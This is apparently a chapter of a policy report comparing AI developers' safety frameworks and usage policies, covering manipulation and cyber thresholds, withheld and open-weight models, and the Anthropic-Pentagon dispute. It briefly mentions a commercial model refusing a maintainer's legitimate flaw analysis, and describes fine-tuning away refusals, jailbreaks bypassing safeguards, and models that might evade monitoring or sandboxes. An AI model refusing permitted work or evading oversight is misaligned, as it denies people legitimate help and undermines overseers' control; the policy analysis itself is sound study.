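OpenAI's criteria help identify risks that need early attention, but a developer also has to consider whether a usage policy could handle them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, adds further considerations, including how quickly the harm arrives, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether it could set off other harms. These lists, together with the trouble developers have had enforcing their usage policies, suggest four tests.

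One question is whether the harm rises sharply with the model's ability. A model that repeats a textbook gives a would-be poisoner very little, while a model that can find the fault in a failed protocol may supply the missing skill, so it makes sense to watch for that change. But a landlord's ranking of applicants can do as much harm when it comes from a weak model, so a capability threshold for tenant screening would cover either nearly every model or none.

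The choice of rule also depends on whether a single successful misuse would be catastrophic. Developers enforce usage policies largely by closing accounts after they detect a violation. This works tolerably against spam, because the first thousand messages do little damage, but poorly against a pathogen that someone needs to release only once.

The choice of rule also depends on whether the request reveals the harmful purpose. The landlord states his purpose, so a developer can set conditions on his use without affecting anyone else. The virologist's question could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, so the developer has to restrict the ability itself, at least for people it has not checked.

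Finally, some harms are easier to undo than others. Nobody can undo an epidemic, but a rejected tenant may be able to correct the misread payslip and apply again, though perhaps after weeks in temporary housing. Speed matters too, because a harm that builds up over months gives other people time to notice and respond.

The tests can conflict, and passing one is not enough to decide which rule should cover a risk. A use restriction is precise and easy to apply when the user's purpose is visible, but that is not a reason to drop a threshold if the harm would be catastrophic. Anthropic, for example, bans work on making pathogens more lethal and also has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. It is harder to decide whether to create a threshold for a danger that a usage policy already partly covers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made different decisions about persuasion.

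### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk in the beta version of its framework: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025 it removed persuasion and said it would address that risk through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

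OpenAI presented the new categories as the result of applying its five criteria, but did not say in its announcement which of them persuasion failed. Persuasion probably meets the first two, because a very persuasive model could plausibly contribute to a disaster and researchers can measure changes in people's opinions. Severity is more doubtful, because OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and economic damage. A stolen election, however serious, would qualify only if it led to one of these. The risk may also not be new, since people ran effective propaganda campaigns long before 2021, although they could not hold a separate conversation with every voter.

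The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. A false belief usually spreads over days or months, during which journalists, opponents and friends can argue against it. But some consequences are permanent. For example, a voter who changes her mind after an election cannot take back her vote.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion, and quoted Shyam Krishna, a researcher in AI policy, who said that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised a different change. OpenAI no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

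There is a good case for OpenAI's choice. Persuasion is part of teaching, advertising, medicine and ordinary conversation, and a developer could not use a threshold to decide which persuasion to stop. A ban on campaigning is much more specific. Investigators can also examine how a group of accounts acts together, which is how OpenAI dealt with the Russian campaign built around a supposed Israeli think tank.

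But persuasion also does poorly on the test of visible purpose, because the people behind that campaign had good reason to hide their purpose, as did the studio that filled its dating apps with invented people. A usage policy also gives a company no reason to find out how persuasive its next model will be. When OpenAI removed the category, it gave up a commitment to measure a model's persuasiveness before release and to strengthen safeguards if the model reached a set level. The remaining protection depends partly on a usage policy that OpenAI has replaced at least twice since.

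### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings. The company told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that it was still tracking the ability and had developed new evaluations, some with human participants.

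Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the manipulation threshold but labels it "exploratory". Google warns that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that the company may change the threshold substantially. A model reaches the threshold if its effect on beliefs and behaviour over the course of its interactions could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The definition gives no figure for how large the effect must be.

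Google accepts that this kind of harm is relatively slow and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It argues that both points count against measures that would seriously hold back innovation, and recommends security slightly above RAND's level 2. OpenAI might have used the same argument to explain why it dropped persuasion, but Google uses it to decide how strongly to protect the model's weights.

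Google's approach seems better suited than the other to a danger that nobody yet understands well. The company has to keep testing for manipulation, but it does not have to treat a persuasive model like one that can design a pathogen. But the threshold is vague enough that Google could interpret it in its own favor when a commercially important model comes close, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the company wrong.

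### Measuring manipulation in people

In March, Google DeepMind (2026) published a method for testing manipulation. The researchers recruit participants, record their attitudes on a subject, and randomly assign them to three groups. One group has no contact with AI. The other two interact with a model that the researchers have steered, explicitly for one group and not explicitly for the other. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on their views, survey them, and explain the experiment.

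The group without AI is essential, because people may change their minds after reading or thinking about a subject for any reason. Suppose that support for a proposal rises from 50 to 56 on a 100-point scale among people who talk to the model, and from 50 to 52 among those who do not. The effect of the model is the difference between the two changes:

(56 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 4 points

These figures are hypothetical, but the calculation shows what a test of this design can establish. The behavioural part is equally important, since someone may report a new opinion without acting on it.

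Google DeepMind separates efficacy (whether manipulation works) from propensity (how readily a model attempts it). This distinction helps in choosing a rule. If a model manipulates people mainly when a user tells it to, a use restriction addresses much of the problem. If it does so without being told to, there may be no user to blame, and the developer has to change the model.

Even a precise result would be difficult to turn into a threshold for catastrophe. A model that spoke to a million voters and changed the votes of 1 per cent of them would move 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close election but not a landslide. The consequences would also depend on how many people the model reached, how long the effect lasted, and whether the other side had a similar model. An experiment can establish only how persuasive the model is. It can still give a developer early warning if each new model is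 clearly more persuasive than the last, which a campaigning ban cannot do.

Google still had its manipulation threshold in April 2026. OpenAI still had none in September, when it applied its framework to Astra and linked the assessment to the April 2025 version. By then OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported, which means persuasion could return. OpenAI's framework still partly covers one narrow form of persuasion, because its research category for long-range autonomy includes attacks in which a model deceives people to get past a system's defences.

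Anthropic's framework has no threshold for manipulation either, but the company had outside groups test for it in at least one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Cyberattacks in three frameworks

The case for a threshold is stronger for cyberattacks. A model that explains a known flaw adds little to what an attacker can find online, but one that discovers new flaws and exploits them unaided could let a few people do the work of many experts. A user's purpose is also hard to identify, because an authorised tester and a criminal may ask for the same code.

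Most intrusions are far from catastrophic, and much ordinary cybercrime requires no advanced model, which weakens the case. Companies can also repair flawed software and restore systems from backups, although they cannot retrieve stolen secrets. The three developers have weighed these facts differently.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two levels, High and Critical | At High, safeguards against misuse before outside release; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
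| Google | One level, for help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Security slightly above RAND's level 2, and outside release only if Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy | No specific requirement in that policy; a separate compliance framework covers cyberattacks |

OpenAI gives another reason for its threshold. A model with strong hacking skills that can also act independently for long periods might get around the company's monitoring and isolated test environments. OpenAI could then lose its ability to detect any other danger.

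Google is less worried about the theft of a model with these skills because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It therefore recommends the same level of security as for manipulation. That expectation may prove right over several years, but a hospital with old software could remain exposed long after larger organisations have adapted.

Anthropic does not explain in its current policy why it has no cyber threshold, but its definition of catastrophic risk may be part of the reason. The definition refers generally to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This appears to be a higher bar than OpenAI's. An attack that closed a country's banks for a month might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without destabilising the world.

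Despite the omission, Anthropic has a written plan for cyberattacks, in a document less well known than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet California's requirements, describes how the company assesses and reduces the risk.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's skill in cybersecurity. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human direction.

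One test used flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had since fixed. The previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview could produce them very reliably, although Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences for the test. Mythos Preview was also the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours, though the network had no active defenders. It failed another simulation involving industrial equipment, and it found no new way to escape an up-to-date, properly configured test environment.

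These results did not cross a threshold in Anthropic's main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to a footnote, the decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if everyone had access to the model.

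Anthropic instead responded to a dangerous ability with a use restriction and a short list of users. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. It monitored three kinds of activity: those that rarely have an innocent purpose, such as writing computer worms; exploit development, which may be legitimate but could cause great harm; and looking for flaws, which is common defensive work. It blocked none of these for its trusted partners, but planned to block the first kind and much of the second in models for the public.

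The episode is evidence that a company may act cautiously even when its framework does not require it to. Five days earlier, Anthropic had clarified in its policy that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Relying on discretion was faster, because nobody had to define a threshold and agree on a test before protecting the public.

It also leaves outsiders with less to rely on. Anthropic had not promised in the policy to withhold a model with these skills, so it could have released Mythos Preview without breaking the policy. OpenAI's High level, by contrast, includes models that automate the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, and Mythos Preview appears to fit that description. If OpenAI had built it, the company would have needed adequate safeguards before any outside release, though its leaders would still have decided what was adequate.

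METR's template shows how a developer could make such a rule more precise. In one example, a model reaches a cyber threshold if it succeeds half the time on attack problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then verify customers before giving them access to the advanced attack abilities. The ten-hour network simulation suggests that Mythos Preview was near or past this threshold, but one simulation cannot establish a success rate across many problems. METR offers the threshold as an illustration and warns that the accompanying safeguards may not be sufficient.

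In June Anthropic turned this one-off restriction into a more general arrangement, the paired release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Automated research and surveillance

Some risks appear in only one kind of document. All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research, which is hard to cover in a usage policy because the work is legal and usually beneficial, and the developer itself is often the main user. The harm would come from the combined speed of thousands of research tasks, none of which looks wrong on its own. Google also expects lasting consequences if someone steals a model that can do this work, because the thief could use it to build more powerful ones.

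A threshold alone leaves a gap in protection once customers can use the model. At its High level for self-improvement, OpenAI lists security against theft as the specific safeguard, but not the protections against misuse that it lists for biology and cyberattacks. A customer could therefore use a model to speed up its own careless AI research without triggering any safeguard designed for that danger. A use restriction would be hard to write, however, because the developer would have to distinguish careless research from careful research.

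Surveillance is the opposite case because Anthropic's usage policy restricts it and Google's rules have prohibited tracking people without their consent, but none of the three frameworks has a threshold for it. This is sensible in many ways. A modest model can sort messages or match names to a list, and the harm depends on who is watching, whom they watch, and what they do with the results. Police using a model under a warrant may need the same capability as police using it to find protesters.

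A model's ability still matters more than this division suggests. Reading every message sent in a city would once have required thousands of clerks, but a reliable model could make it affordable. OpenAI's "net new" criterion covers outcomes that become possible only at a new scale or cost, so mass surveillance might meet it. The damage can also be permanent for someone imprisoned because of what the system found. If developers treat surveillance only as a matter of permitted use, their frameworks do not commit them to measuring how much cheaper each model makes it. Protection then depends on terms that a powerful customer may ask to change, which is the subject of a later dispute over surveillance and weapons.

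When neither document covers a risk, several protections can be missing at once. Without a threshold, the developer has not promised to test for the ability, strengthen security around the weights, or delay a release, and it may also have no clear grounds for closing an account if no suitable use restriction exists. The staff responsible for each document can also reasonably assume that the other group is handling the problem.

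One way to narrow this gap is Google's Tracked Capability Levels, which since April 2026 have covered dangers that are significant but less than severe, with proportionate safeguards. One level covers weapons, and another covers models that might evade basic oversight. Google has no such level for cyberattacks or manipulation, where smaller harms are already common, but says it may add more levels as it learns more about the threats.

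## Open-weight models

Anthropic could limit Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations because it kept the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option, along with monitoring, classifiers and account bans. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the loss is permanent, since anyone can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on a private system.

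When a virologist runs a downloaded model on her laboratory's computers, the developer cannot block its answers or see what she asks. If a landlord uses a downloaded model on his own computer to rank rental applicants, the developer can still forbid him to discriminate, but only through the licence that comes with the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model has to decide before release whether its abilities are too dangerous. Anthropic could retrain Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch and apply the new version to everyone, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and copies stay in circulation even after the developer releases a safer version. The developer must also consider how other people could modify the model. They can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests or to get better at a dangerous task, so tests of the released version may underestimate the risk.

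Developers and users accept the drawbacks of open weights because they also have advantages. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' records there, and a company can adapt a model without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

### Use restrictions as licence terms

Developers of open-weight models tend to prohibit more uses than closed developers do. In Klyman's 2024 comparison, open-weight developers' policies prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for closed developers. One explanation he gives is that a ban has fewer drawbacks for a developer that often cannot enforce it against individual users.

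The legal basis for enforcement is also shaky. Most of these licences are copyright licences, which let people copy a work on certain conditions. They depend on copyright protecting the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect weights, in which case developers cannot make later use conditional on their terms. Klyman also cites the objection that people who accept a licence need not enforce it against those they pass the model to, and that the developer cannot sue those later users either.

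Cautious businesses may comply anyway, but *The Mirage* warns that such terms may discourage honest researchers from testing a model while doing little to stop people who mean harm.

Many developers impose no use restrictions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten conditions of the standard definition of open source, one of which rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that bans military use does not qualify as open source. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) counted licences on Hugging Face and found that 12.1 per cent of models had a licence with behavioural restrictions, while 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source licence. The split was not by country. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Tencent's Hunyuan-large came with use restrictions, whereas prominent models from Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba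 did not.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta relied heavily on licence terms. Its Llama 2 policy contained 44 of the 127 prohibited uses Klyman catalogued, tied with Stability AI's for the most among open developers. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military uses, espionage, malware, fake reviews and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. It also forbids discrimination in housing, but it does not require a landlord who ranks applicants with the model to review the ranking or tell applicants about it. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, which it has few other ways to discover.

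In November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described one such violation. Six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2. They had fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions that would help with operational decisions. Two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company had separately described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies.

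Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but it could not take the model back. ChatBIT's military value is doubtful because the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, questioned what they could have achieved with so few. However, the licence would have been just as ineffective at preventing them from building a more capable tool.

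That same month, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, and said that Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. NDTV reported that this was an exception to Meta's ban on military use. American contractors had reason to want written permission because they could be sued. The ban therefore seems to have mattered more to the users Meta was happy to serve than to those it wanted to keep out.

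### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 under a permissive licence rather than one with a long list of forbidden uses. It relied mainly on a test of what an attacker could do with the larger model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe carrying out this test at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker would do, using OpenAI's own training methods.

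The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused them, though it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do better in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another to solve hacking puzzles. They compared these versions with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold.

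The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It performed about as well as o3 on separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. The hacking version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

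According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI had also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and found that an existing open model already scored about as well on most tests.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful questions, because an attacker can remove the refusals. But the result is only as reliable as the imitation of the attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools simple. They also acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out before training. That filtering may have had little effect. OpenAI had roughly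 halved several sets of biological data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave trusted partners access during the delay. The company published the weights in late August. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

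Z.ai had published no safety framework as of July, so outsiders had no threshold to judge the decision against. They also cannot tell what the extra two weeks achieved. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service, but people who download the weights get only the training.

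That training appears to have been weak. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but outside tests of the previous model, GLM-5.2, also found gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. They didn't stop the model from helping to develop exploits, but it seemed harder to jailbreak than some other Chinese open models.

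Stronger refusals would have been of limited help, since OpenAI's team had trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. An amateur would not need to know how to do this, because people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

GLM-5.3 also casts doubt on how far a test like OpenAI's can be trusted. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.ai reports that its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Anyone with similar skills and resources could have attempted the same with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Some governments have the resources of a leading AI company, though few criminals do.

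Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 allows people to use, alter and sell the model. Unusually, it also requires any company that offers the model to others as a service, and whose group has annual revenue above $10 billion, to pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. Restricting hosts is sensible because they can monitor requests, which Z.ai cannot do. But the revenue limit exempts smaller hosts, which someone with bad intentions can use instead.

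When Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, it had a written safety framework with capability thresholds to apply. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Ergo as the strongest American open-weight model. Outsiders can hold Amazon to its framework, but the company can no more withdraw a released model after a mistake than Z.ai can.

### Marginal risk

Developers often defend an open release by arguing that its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible, is low. If criminals can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, withholding another one protects few people and deprives everyone else of its benefits. OpenAI followed this reasoning in its second question about gpt-oss.

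KIberblick makes a similar argument about GLM-5.3, noting that even the most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes and that anyone with suitable hardware could also have afforded $20 for access to a commercial model. This comparison leaves out the commercial model's safeguards, and an attacker can rent GLM-5.3 from a host without owning the hardware. KIberblick acknowledges that no provider can block the use of a self-hosted model. This can also help defenders, and KIberblick mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model had refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own project.

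The trouble with judging each release by its marginal risk is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose models become seriously dangerous at 80 points on some scale, and the best open model scores 60. Five developers in turn each release a model that is four points better than the last:

60 + (5 × 4) = 80

Each developer can truthfully say that it added very little, but together they have reached the danger point. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. A fixed capability threshold accounts for absolute risk because it stays at 80 however good the existing models are.

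If a careless developer has already released a model that scores 82, a threshold that leads a careful developer to withhold one that scores 81 gives up that model's benefits without making anyone much safer. The marginal-risk argument is therefore more persuasive once a dangerous ability is widely available than while models are still approaching it. Even then, the developer should check that the existing model is as cheap, reliable and easy to use as its own, since test scores may miss these differences.

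### How long a closed model's restrictions matter

Restrictions on a closed model keep an ability from people who would misuse it only until an open model catches up. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Later measurements of open models, including those collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, mostly show a lag of six months or less.

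| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

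Raschka measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model to match each open model's score. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

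*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Public tests may therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

A few months' head start can be very useful to defenders against cyberattacks. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. By Z.ai's figures, it was about as good as the best closed models at finding vulnerabilities but still worse at exploiting them.

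Finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The cost of other attacks is falling too. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable.

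The same delay would help less in biology, where developing a vaccine or building a stockpile can take years. It does not help the thirty rental applicants, because open models have long been able to rank tenants. Anthropic's rules can improve how a landlord uses Claude, but a landlord who dislikes them can switch to a downloaded model the same day.

Open-weight models take time to match each new closed model, so there will usually be some abilities that only a closed developer can restrict. Restrictions on older abilities need regular review because open-weight models may have caught up. Once criminals can download a model that writes exploits, refusing the same help to a security tester protects fewer people but hinders the tester as much as before.

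## When a government customer rejects use restrictions

A private customer who dislikes Anthropic's rules can switch to another model but cannot make the company change them. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to force a change by demanding the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

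### A usage policy for governments

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy would stop an intelligence agency from doing much of its work. The company therefore uses its right to make exceptions for selected government customers, adjusting the restrictions to suit their public mission and legal authority.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what the Pentagon received under this arrangement. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations,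 which could get an ordinary customer banned. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes what autonomous warfare could involve. A model might, on its own, identify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met, and launch the strike.

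Both limits existed only in the contract, so they worked only if the Pentagon complied. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov's monitoring gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. For a long time the Pentagon did not seem to mind the limits, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

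### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" term, which would let the military and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

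Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been exchanging draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, since December. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Compelling supply would treat Claude as essential, which is hard to reconcile with designating it too dangerous to use.

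Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

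On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws, and within days the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed in February to "all lawful use" of its Grok models on classified systems, with no publicly known exceptions.

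OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and published some of the agreement's wording. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed these systems as "safety theater".

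Google reportedly followed in April with a contract allowing use for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that Google does not intend its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no veto over lawful military decisions.

These terms are less similar to Anthropic's than they sound. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses whether or not they were legal, while OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on what law and policy already require. But OpenAI may be better able to notice a violation. If its safety systems work as it describes, they can detect or block some forbidden requests. Anthropic had stricter terms but no way to see whether the Pentagon was following them.

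Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### The ruling in California

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her case concerned the President's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company, and the designation under section 3252, a law on military purchasing.

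The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down after handing it over. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

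The remaining question was trust. Michael had complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. The officials' behaviour also made it hard to believe that they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract that "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

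Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Hegseth also had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

The ruling protects Anthropic's use restrictions less than it might seem. Anthropic won because it had a right to criticise the government in public. Guariglia (2026), writing for a digital rights group that supported the company, notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the court did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Lin also said repeatedly that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI supplier it likes, so it could have ended the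 contract over the two limits.

### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because Congress had given that court sole authority to review it. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

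The judges upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader than section 3252. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use.

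Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and this training has more than once stopped government users from completing a task. Katsas thought Anthropic's lack of a hidden switch for turning Claude off did not settle the question, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

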